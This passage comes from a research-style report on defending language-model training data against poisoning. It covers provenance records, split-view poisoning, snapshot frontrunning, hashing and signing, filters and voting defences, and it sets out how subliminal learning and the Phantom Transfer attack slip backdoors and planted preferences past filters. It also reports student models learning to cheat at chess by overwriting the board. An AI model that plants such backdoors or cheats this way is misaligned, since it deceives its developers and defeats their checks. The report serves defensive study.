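| Page address | The site's page on brake pads | High: groups pages by site |
| Fetch time | 14 June 2026, 14:02 | High: separates pages from before and after a break-in |
| Hash of the text | A 64-character code | High: finds exact copies elsewhere |
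| Extraction program | Name, version, settings | High if the fault arose at this step |
| Quality score | 0.81, passed | Some: shows how the page got through |
| Near-copies removed | 14 other addresses | High: shows how far the text had spread |
| Output file | Part 317 | High: shows what to delete |
| Copies in the training mix | 3 | Some: shows how often the model read it |
| Recipients | Two model teams | High: shows whom to warn |

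Suppose an employee notices the same odd sentence about brake fluid on 30 pages. The addresses belong to 30 different sites, so blocking one site won't help. Earlier Common Crawl copies of the pages lack the sentence, so somebody added it shortly before June. The team pulls every page from those 30 sites, perhaps 4,000. At a minute per page, one person could read them in 67 hours, whereas reading the full collection would take 19 years without a break. The team can delete what it finds and warn the two model teams.

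The record wouldn't show why those 30 sites had the same problem. They might share a hosting company or a faulty plugin, but none of the formats has a standard field for either. The record also wouldn't identify the person who added the sentence. The Croissant specification's example of a crawled file lists the Common Crawl Foundation as the responsible agent, which is correct for the download but doesn't help find the writer.

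### What two audits found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the quality of existing licence records for 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). They looked up each dataset's licence on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, then searched papers and code repositories for the terms its creators had set. The three sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the search, about 30% still had no identified licence.

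The paper also reports that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it analysed were in a different category from the team's own finding. That could be taken to mean that two-thirds of the labels were wrong, but the paper's counts show that most of the mismatches were gaps:

| Hugging Face entry compared with the audit | Datasets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agree (including 395 for which neither found a licence) | 655 | 35% |
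| No licence given, but the audit found one | 894 | 48% |
| Licence given, but the audit found none | 175 | 9% |
| Both have a licence, in different categories | 134 | 7% |

In 122 of those 134 conflicts, the site's label allowed commercial use although the creators had limited the data to non-commercial or academic use. The team thinks contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Unlike a missing label, a wrong one gives the developer no reason to investigate.

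Information about sources was also incomplete. The team's volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to work out where the text had come from, because the original sources were often lost after several rounds of repackaging. Even then, the makers of 7% of the datasets (about 130) had never identified the web pages they drew on. If some of those pages were poisoned, nobody could use the published records to find which datasets had copied them.

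*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 public datasets: 3,717 of text, 95 of speech and 104 of video. It found no licence or statement of intended use for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. The text figure is lower than the first audit's 30%, but the second sample was twice as large and included newer datasets, so the drop doesn't show that anyone repaired the older records.

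The second audit also compared each dataset's licence with the terms on its sources. For 79% of the text, measured in tokens, a source restricted commercial use but the dataset's own licence was permissive or missing. The same was true of 55% of the speech and 65% of the video, measured in hours. The researchers attributed this to people repackaging and relicensing datasets without passing on the documentation. Records of synthetic text datasets also lacked detail. The most common entry for the generator, used for 15% of these datasets, was ChatGPT with no version given. If one version of ChatGPT proved to be compromised, those entries would not show which datasets were affected.

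Neither audit looked for poison, and their text samples covered fine-tuning data, not the web crawls used in pretraining. They also concentrated on licences, which an investigator needs less than addresses and times. But licences are the part of the record that creators and users have a legal reason to get right. If those are missing this often, fetch times and processing steps are unlikely to be recorded more reliably.

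### What a good record cannot prove

In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley responds to the 250-document experiment by calling for a shared British framework for proving that training data is "clean, verified, and auditable". He is right that an audit needs records, and he notes that Britain has no standard for what counts as a trusted training dataset. But provenance records can't show that data is clean. An attacker who owns a website can publish a poisoned page on it, and the crawler will still record the correct address, time and hash.

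A provenance record can make poisoned data look more trustworthy. A crawl stores each page as a unit, so a comment planted under an article on a well-known site would be recorded under that site's address and share its reputation. Someone who buys a lapsed domain also takes over its address. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, but this helps a developer trace poisoned text only if the developer recorded the exact revision it copied.

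Records can also be false. A supplier may invent a source, or an employee may fill a gap with a guess. Signing a false entry doesn't make it accurate. The Stanford framework suggests protecting provenance with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to alter, but this would also preserve entries that were false from the start.

In the brake-fluid example, the record became useful only after somebody had noticed the sentence. It then let the team cut 10 million suspects to 4,000 and delete the bad pages, and the same details would help with poison found years later. Against unnoticed poison, a record helps only if the developer uses it to decide what to admit. Articles from the Pravda network, for example, would arrive with accurate addresses, but the developer would still need a reason to distrust them.

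Admission rules based on provenance can make anonymous poisoning more expensive, but some add very little to the cost. Suppose a developer accepts at most ten pages from any site it doesn't know. An attacker who wants 250 pages in the dataset then needs 25 sites, which would cost about $250 a year at around $10 per domain name. If the developer also requires two years of archived history, the attacker must wait, buy older domains or break into established sites. This would be a real obstacle, but it would also exclude honest new sites. Requiring a signed record for every page would exclude nearly all of the web, since hardly any ordinary pages have one.

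### Who pays, what stays secret and what is already lost

The automatically generated part of a record takes little storage. If each of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents had a 500-byte entry, the entries would take up about 1.6 terabytes, compared with very roughly 18 terabytes for the text itself at four bytes per token. Finding out where an older or repackaged dataset came from takes a lot of human work, as the audits' volunteers discovered.

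The people who document a dataset often aren't the ones who benefit. A university group that publishes a dataset gains little from documenting it thoroughly, while every company that trains on it saves time. Mahari and colleagues add that closer copyright scrutiny discourages developers from recording sources, because a careful list could help someone sue them. Some companies do have their own reasons to pay for documentation. IBM, facing a growing number of internal requests to clear data for use, helped to create the Alliance's standards and tested whether they would speed up the process. Buyers can also make records a condition of purchase, but most data on the web has no seller.

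Developers treat their choice of sources as a trade secret, since the mix affects how good a model is. A public list would also show attackers which sites were worth breaking into. But developers can keep a full record without publishing all of it, even where the law demands a public summary. A developer could show the full record to an auditor who is bound to keep it confidential, or answer narrow questions, such as whether its data contains pages fetched from a particular domain in a particular month. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor or the developer's answers.

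Developers can recover some details about data they acquired before anyone kept records. Common Crawl's archives store each page's address and fetch time, so a developer can try to match old text against them. Other collections offer weaker evidence. The first audit estimated the age of a dataset's text from the dataset's publication date, which shows only that the text is no newer than that date. This still helps a little, because a copy that has not changed since 2020 can't contain poison written in 2026. Where nothing can be recovered, the entry should be "unknown", and the developer can then replace the data or avoid repeating it many times in the training mix.

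### Why a shared format is worth more

A developer's records of its own steps, however thorough, can't restore source details that were lost before it received the data. The research papers in Olmo 3's training data, for example, passed through two earlier datasets, so they were handed over three times, counting the handover from their original source. If each handover independently kept the source details for 90% of the documents, 73% would still have them at the end. At 70% per handover, only 34% would.

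A shared format reduces these losses because a program can copy the fields from one dataset to the next without anyone interpreting them. If a site proves to be compromised, the same search for its pages would work on every dataset in that format. If one source is recorded in a datasheet, another in Croissant and a third in a supplier's spreadsheet, a person has to read and translate each record before copying it, and someone in a hurry will probably keep the licence and drop the rest.

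Some work has gone into joining the formats up. Croissant uses PROV, so tools built for PROV can interpret its links. OASIS says the Data & Trust Alliance spent 18 months mapping its standards to existing initiatives, and that Hugging Face's model cards now incorporate the Alliance's framework. However, model cards describe finished models, so a dataset could still pass between developers without that information. Large companies shaped the Alliance's fields around data they buy and share under contract, while Croissant spread through the sites where researchers publish datasets. Croissant is better placed to cover web text because it can describe single pages and is already present on those sites.

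People who use the same field names also need to understand them the same way. Annotators who tried Croissant on ten datasets found most of it easy to understand but had trouble with some pairs of fields, such as "creator" and "publisher". If those two were mixed up in a poisoning case, investigators could contact the company that hosts a dataset when they need the people who built it.

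## Checking that data has not changed before training

A provenance record may include a file's hash, but the hash only helps if someone checks it against the file used for training. Before training, the data passes through websites, hosting services, download programs and the developer's own storage, and someone could alter it at any of these points. An integrity check detects changes since an earlier version of the file, but it can't show that the earlier version was trustworthy.

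### Two weaknesses in web datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what an attacker could gain when developers do not check whether data has changed before training. Carlini and colleagues presented it at a leading security conference in 2024, and its figures describe datasets as they stood in 2022 and 2023.

Publishers often release image datasets only as lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would take up hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Developers sometimes download the images years later, and by then an attacker may have bought an expired domain on the list and replaced its images. This is called split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content.

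They checked ten datasets for expired domains, including these five:

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
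| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

The oldest lists had the most expired domains, but new lists had some too. The COYO figure for $1,000 dates from the day the dataset was released. Compiling the list had taken nearly a year, and some domains had lapsed by then. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000.

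The team tested whether this would affect a model by swapping pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image-recognition model on it. An attacker can't change the captions in a published list, so the team chose pictures whose existing captions suited the purpose, on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. Swapping 1,000 pictures per target made the model mislabel six of ten chosen images. In a parallel test, swapping the same number made a safety filter wrongly flag nine of ten harmless images.

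The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, answered every request for a picture with an error message and counted the requests. In six months, more than 800 dataset downloads would have received whatever the domains' owner chose to send. The researchers then searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The one suspicious match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. This search would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying its domain.

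The other weakness is that attackers can sometimes predict when data will be copied. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live pages and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers reverse about half of all vandalism within five minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The schedule was public and regular enough for an attacker to edit an article shortly before it was copied, which the researchers call frontrunning.

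Using 18 months of edit history, and without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have put malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. Account bans and limits on editing speed would lower the figure. Of 35 other languages they tested, 22 were more exposed than English, and estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when each article will be copied. Models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

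### Publishing hashes with the links

The publisher of a list can prevent split-view poisoning by computing a hash of every picture when collecting it and releasing the hashes with the addresses. The download program computes the hash of each picture it receives and discards any that doesn't match. With SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 32-byte hash, nobody knows how to make a different picture that matches an existing hash. The hashes for a list of 5.8 billion pictures would take up only about 190 gigabytes.

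The publisher has to provide the hashes, and the developer then has to check them. When the study began, two small face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts could check them. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets added hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. According to img2dataset's PyPI page, hash checking is off by default and some of the pictures it rejects are "actually still good".

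The main drawback of checking hashes is that it can reject a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again in 2023. Of 3.3 million, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the available pictures, although most had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing them. The researchers say the publishers of LAION-400M made hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

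Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep many harmless pictures that an exact hash check rejects, but attackers can design pictures to fool them. A developer could instead accept mismatched pictures only from domains that have had the same owner since the list came out. This would block anyone who bought an expired domain, but not an intruder on an existing site. The study did not measure how many pictures this rule would keep.

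### Poison that was there before the first hash

A hash identifies the content that was at an address when the hash was computed. LAION, the non-profit research organisation behind several of these datasets, computed hashes for its 5.8-billion-link collection, LAION-5B, in early 2023 in response to the study. According to LAION (2024), the links came from Common Crawl data up to September 2022. If LAION hashed fresh downloads, any picture that an attacker had swapped in between the crawl and the hashing would have received a valid hash.

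Carlini and colleagues describe the new hashes as SHA-256, but LAION's own account mentions MD5, an older method that allows someone to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who buys an expired domain still couldn't make a file that matches the hash of a stranger's picture, but someone who had placed a picture before the hashing could have prepared a harmful one with the same hash.

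LAION-5B also contained bad material from the start. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. These images would have passed a hash check on download because they had not changed. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared its hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images, so it could find matches without opening any files. It removed 2,236 links and released a revised version in August 2024.

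This clean-up worked because specialists had spent years compiling lists of known images. No such list would include a poisoned comment of the kind Graf and colleagues studied, and if the comment was already on the page when the crawler saved it, it would pass every later check.

### Signing the dataset

An attacker who can alter the list of links can also alter the hashes in it. A digital signature makes such changes detectable by tying the list to its publisher. *Sentry* (2025) describes using Sigstore, a signing system developed for software, on datasets and models. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore links a short-lived signing key to that identity and records the signature in a public log. Anyone who downloads the dataset can check that the signature matches the file, belongs to the expected publisher and appears in the log.

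A dishonest or hacked publisher could give one developer a different list of training data from the one everyone else receives. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a public log of the addresses, captions and hashes in each release, so that recipients can confirm they have the same version.

Signing takes little computing time. Even at one gigabyte per second, a single processor could hash 240 terabytes, the size of a full LAION-5B download according to PyPI, in less than three days. The publisher has to protect its account, because anyone who stole it could produce valid signatures. A signature also does not show whether the publisher inspected the contents.

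In joint guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and five partner agencies recommend digital signatures for trusted revisions of data. Signing seems more established for finished models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a common model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and a 2025 announcement that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue.

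### Randomising or delaying snapshots

Hashes and signatures do not help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the official snapshot when Wikipedia publishes it. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes that only the snapshot's host can make.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so an edit made at the start would last about a tenth of the day. The researchers calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The 10.5% left unprotected is higher than their 6.5% estimate for the existing system, but only because they deliberately estimated low, counting an edit as a failure whenever its timing was in doubt. Random order also works less well against someone who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.

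Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. This would increase the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, and a one-day delay matters little to a model that takes months to train. But the delay helps only if editors notice the vandalism, so an attacker could target rarely viewed articles or Wikipedias in less common languages, or insert errors that look plausible.

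Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Developers needn't wait for one, because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. They can use an older version of each article, such as the last one that stood unchallenged for a week, though this requires processing the edit history.

Common Crawl is harder to protect. It has no editors to review changes, and an honest site may completely rewrite a page between crawls. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only content that appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison more sites. This would also exclude accurate information found on only one site, so it suits common facts better than specialist knowledge.

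### Keeping a reviewed copy

A developer can avoid the problem of changing links by downloading and reviewing the files once, then using that copy for every training run. According to PyPI, downloading LAION-5B took ten machines a week. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing its 240 terabytes would cost around $5,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of training a large model but a lot for a university group. Publishers could distribute the files themselves, but they would face the copyright and privacy problems that led them to publish links instead.

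A fixed copy also keeps its mistakes. When LAION withdrew its dataset, it could only urge people who already had copies to delete or clean them. It later published a revised list of links, so that they could delete from their copies any links it no longer included, without downloading everything again. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links so that comparing the lists would not reveal which few led to illegal images. A developer with a private copy and no contact with the publisher would probably never hear about the problem.

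### Signing each processing step

Data can also change inside the developer's systems. Suppose one program filters 10 million pages, another shuffles them, and an intruder adds 250 documents to the filtered pages before the second program runs. A hash of the original download wouldn't reveal this, because filtering has legitimately changed the files. But if each program signs a record of the hashes of its input and output, the shuffler's input hash won't match the filter's output hash.

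Software companies already use this method. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, a system of signed records for checking whether the expected steps produced a file. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning, combining signed records with public logs and trusted hardware that limits who can interfere with each step. The researchers tested a prototype on two example pipelines, so it is unclear how well it works on trillions of tokens.

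A developer can sign its own steps without anyone's permission, but the people who handled the data earlier would have had to sign their own work at the time. The method also assumes that the signing programs are trustworthy. The records would still be consistent if an employee added documents during an approved step or a filter missed a well-written falsehood.

### Proving what a model was trained on

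Signed records describe how a dataset was made, but a customer or regulator may also want to know whether the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) outlines two technical approaches. With cryptographic proof, before training, the developer publishes a code that fixes the dataset's contents, and then proves that every training step used only that data. With attested hardware, the developer trains inside a sealed area of a processor. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running there, and the data's owner can wait for this statement before releasing the data.

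Attested hardware is much faster of the two, but its guarantee depends on the chip. *OVIG* (2026) cites recent research in which AI programs running in trusted hardware were still vulnerable to attacks through the processor's internal workings or the host computer, and it treats such hardware as an incomplete safeguard.

Cryptographic proofs do not require trusting a chip maker. Many use zero-knowledge methods, which let someone verify a calculation without seeing the data behind it. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep neural networks. Generating the proof took just under a second per training step for a network of 10 million parameters. If proof time grew in proportion to size, a model of 13 billion parameters would need about 20 minutes per step, and pretraining takes many thousands of steps.

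Recent work has therefore concentrated on smaller jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning on data the trainer committed to beforehand. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that fine-tuning is the natural starting point because some kinds change only a small adapter and leave the rest of the model fixed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as still at the prototype stage. It covers ZkAudit, which lets a developer commit to its data and weights and later answer auditors' questions about them with proofs. An auditor might use a similar system to find out how many documents came from a particular domain without seeing the dataset.

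*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that gives up complete proof for speed. It records a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after each training step, along with a hash of that step's data. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

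If a dishonest developer secretly trains on 250 extra documents, each in a different step, the chance that at least one of those steps is among the 1% repeated is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Packing the documents into 25 steps would cut the chance to 22%, but in the 250-document experiments, poison worked less efficiently when many examples shared a batch. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the doses that earlier research found harmful.

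The speed figures were measured on two graphics processors with 100 million tokens, about 1/59,000 of Olmo 3's training mix. The fast version also relies on the assumption that the developer can't forge the behaviour of a scrambled checking program running on the developer's own computer. A regulator would want evidence for that assumption before accepting these certificates from a company with a motive to cheat.

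All these proofs depend on exact matches. If the developer removed a menu from a web page or changed its spacing before training, the hash of the original page won't match the hash of the training text, so an auditor needs the processed version to test whether the model was trained on the page. The proofs also can't reveal poison that was already in the declared dataset.

### Defences that only the host can install

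| Defence | Who has to install it | What a developer can do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes for linked files | Publisher of the list | Reject files from domains that have changed owner |
| Signature on the dataset | Publisher | Compare hashes with other recipients of the same release |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Host of the snapshot | Use older text that has survived later review |
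| Signed processing steps | Everyone who processes the data | Sign its own steps |
| Proof of training data | Developer of the model | Keep hashes of the data used in each run |

The workarounds in the last column are weaker or cost more, and every developer has to repeat them. If the publisher computed hashes once, everyone who uses the list could use them, but users may complain to the publisher when only a third of the dataset passes the check.

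Changing the download program would be easier. If img2dataset checked hashes by default wherever a list includes them, and put mismatched pictures in a separate folder, most people who download these datasets would use the changed pictures only if they chose to. The program's maintainers could do this without the publishers' agreement, but they couldn't add hashes to an older list if nobody had kept the original pictures.

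## Cleansing a dataset: what filters remove and what they miss

Integrity checks miss poison that was already on a page when the crawler copied it, so developers have to find and remove it another way. They usually cleanse in stages, starting with fast rules that cover billions of documents and ending with people who read a few of them. Most of these stages are meant to improve quality, so they remove poison only when it resembles something else the developer wants to remove.

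### Excluding sources, copies and bad writing

Source exclusion comes first because it takes almost no computation per document. The developer drops pages from domains on a blocklist, or accepts only domains that meet a test such as minimum age. This removes known propaganda sites and domains that an attacker bought recently. It misses a planted comment or an intruder's edit on a site with a good reputation.

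Deduplication then removes repeated text. It works well against someone who pastes one passage onto thousands of pages, but not if the text varies from page to page. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document in the 250-document experiment combined an opening of random length from a real document with several hundred randomly chosen tokens, so hardly any two would have matched. Deduplication can also backfire if an attacker has altered the copy it keeps of a popular article.

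Quality classifiers catch poison that reads badly. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes how dataset owners could plant a secret response in a model during pretraining to prove that someone had trained on their data. The researchers did not disguise the planted text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of it as low quality. They add that a perplexity filter, which removes highly unpredictable text, would also catch it. Both filters would probably remove the gibberish in the 250-document experiment, but poison in ordinary prose, such as Hu and colleagues used, would be more likely to pass.

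Toxicity classifiers look for abuse and dangerous content, so they may catch poison that teaches a model to answer harmful requests by showing it harmful answers. They would pass a polite paragraph that gives the wrong drug dose. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that existing defences guard against unintentional toxicity, which means deliberate attacks may get past them.

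Filters work best when the developer can name the unwanted subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a large filtering run to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from pretraining data. The first stage checked each document against a list of prohibited terms, and the 91.58% that contained no more than two of them passed without further review. A small classifier then checked the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

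Poison has no fixed subject, so nobody can write an equivalent list of terms for it. Without one, the classifier would have to read every document. If the computing it needs rose in proportion, it would use about a tenth as much as training does. It would also need examples of poison to learn from, and the next attacker's text may not resemble them.

### Looking for outliers

Outlier detection removes whatever looks unusual, on the assumption that poison has to differ from clean data to change the model. The developer does not need to know what the poison is about. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this assumption in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, using simple classifiers that sort items into two groups, such as spam and legitimate mail.

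"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested five detectors. Two measured how far an example lay from the average of its group, and a third removed examples far from their nearest neighbours. The other two flagged examples that a trained model fitted badly or that departed from the data's main patterns of variation. None of the existing attacks tested could evade these defences. The paper then introduced new attacks designed to evade the detectors. Some placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. Others used only examples that the detectors would accept.

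Adding 3% of poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, even with the defences in place. The attacker in these tests had large advantages, such as knowing the clean data and the training procedure. In a dataset of one billion documents, 3% would also be 30 million documents. But the tests showed that poisoned data need not look odd, and that a defence can appear much stronger than it is when tested only against attackers who don't try to evade it.

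Filters have also done poorly in tests on language models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset and set three outlier detectors to flag 2% of the mixture. It ran each detector on the questions, the answers and both together, and most of these configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms, and it missed most of the poisoned examples.

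Another common rule removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested it on poisoned examples that taught a model to refuse certain requests. Removing the hardest half of 10,000 training examples removed 48% of the poisoned ones, about the same share as removing half at random. Refusing is easier to learn than writing a full answer, so the poisoned examples did not stand out as hard.

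### Letting separately trained models vote

Some researchers responded to adaptive attacks by accepting that poison will get into the dataset and limiting the effect of each poisoned example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method in which the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A hash of each example determines which part it joins, so an inserted example can affect only one model's vote.

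This gives a guarantee for each answer. If n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer can't change unless the attacker inserts or removes more than about (n₁ − n₂)/2 examples. For example, if 20 models split 17 to 3, six insertions could at worst make the vote 11 to 9. The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't have worked on an unpoisoned model.

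The guarantee is larger when each model needs less training data. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 inserted images in a dataset of handwritten digits, but only 20 in one of traffic signs and nine in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raised these bounds by using each example to train several models. Further gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting schemes built on the most data-efficient models are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

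The method is impractical for pretraining. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens among 500 models would give each about 12 billion, as many as the smallest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on.

A smaller number of models might still help in practice. If an attacker's 250 documents were split evenly among 20 parts, each model would train on about 12 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in that experiment. The attacker could respond by planting 20 times as many, but that would take substantially more work. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 models on preference data, which records which of two replies people liked better. The attack altered 10% of the data to make a one-billion-parameter model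 bring up a chosen subject. When the subject was Trump, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against the 20 models voting on each token. The guarantee can't explain this drop, because altering 10% of the data would put poison in every part. The defense requires training 20 models and running all of them for every answer.

### Traits that survive filtering

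All the filters above examine the text, but subliminal learning, first described in 2025, suggests that they can miss the problem when another model wrote the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts the original experiment. Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another version, number sequences passed on broadly harmful behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

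Gisler and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, a small OpenAI model instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained keywords related to the animal. Students trained on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effect was about two to three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student still shifted 18.1 points toward dolphins.

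A liking for dolphins is harmless, but more complicated behaviour can partly pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so part of the backdoor had passed through the number sequences.

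They also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

There are several reasons not to conclude that all machine-written data is dangerous:

- In the chess test and one version of the French test, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to 32 possible next tokens. Someone who downloads a finished text doesn't have these. A second version of the French test used plain text, but it took 4.5 million sequences.
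- The teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen models on numbers from an Olmo teacher and found no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers.
- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small adapter. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same background instructions as training, and in 12.9% without them, against 8.9% for the untrained model.

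Dubiński and colleagues also trained their student models with adapters or similar small additions, so their results don't answer the last objection. For now, the risk seems greatest for developers who fine-tune a model on text generated by a closely related model, which is a common practice.

### An attack tested against eleven defences

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe a poisoning attack that does not require related models. They instructed the teacher, Google's Gemma 3, to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly and in a way that favoured a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns connected with the target, or in which another model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. One poisoned example explains an API as "A software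 intermediary."

Models from other companies still picked up the preference. The researchers then applied defences to the data before fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country and so on. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
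| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random removal of 10%, for comparison | 64 | 80 | 33 | 50 |
| Word-frequency filter tuned to this attack | 80 | 88 | 20 | 52 |
| AI judge with no information on the attack | 74 | 74 | 31 | 58 |
| AI judge with a full description of the attack | 66 | 64 | 22 | 56 |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 44 | 60 | 8 | 44 |

Models trained on clean data almost never named the targets. The filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. Yet the word-frequency filter and the AI judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where an odd trigger word made the poison detectable.

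One of the paper's eleven defences is the random removal used for comparison. Unless otherwise stated, the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Four of the defences search for a minority of unusual examples, and these datasets had no clean majority to compare them with, so their failure is weaker evidence against them than it looks. On a smaller model, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three attacks.

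The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. In the 250-document experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. It is not known why the two attacks differ, or how the preference passes between unrelated models. Developers can still reduce their exposure by limiting how much of a fine-tuning dataset comes from any one model or supplier.

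### Tracing influential examples

If the text shows no sign of poisoning, a developer can use methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour in the trained model. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on subliminal data, using three models of one to seven billion parameters and three animals for each model.

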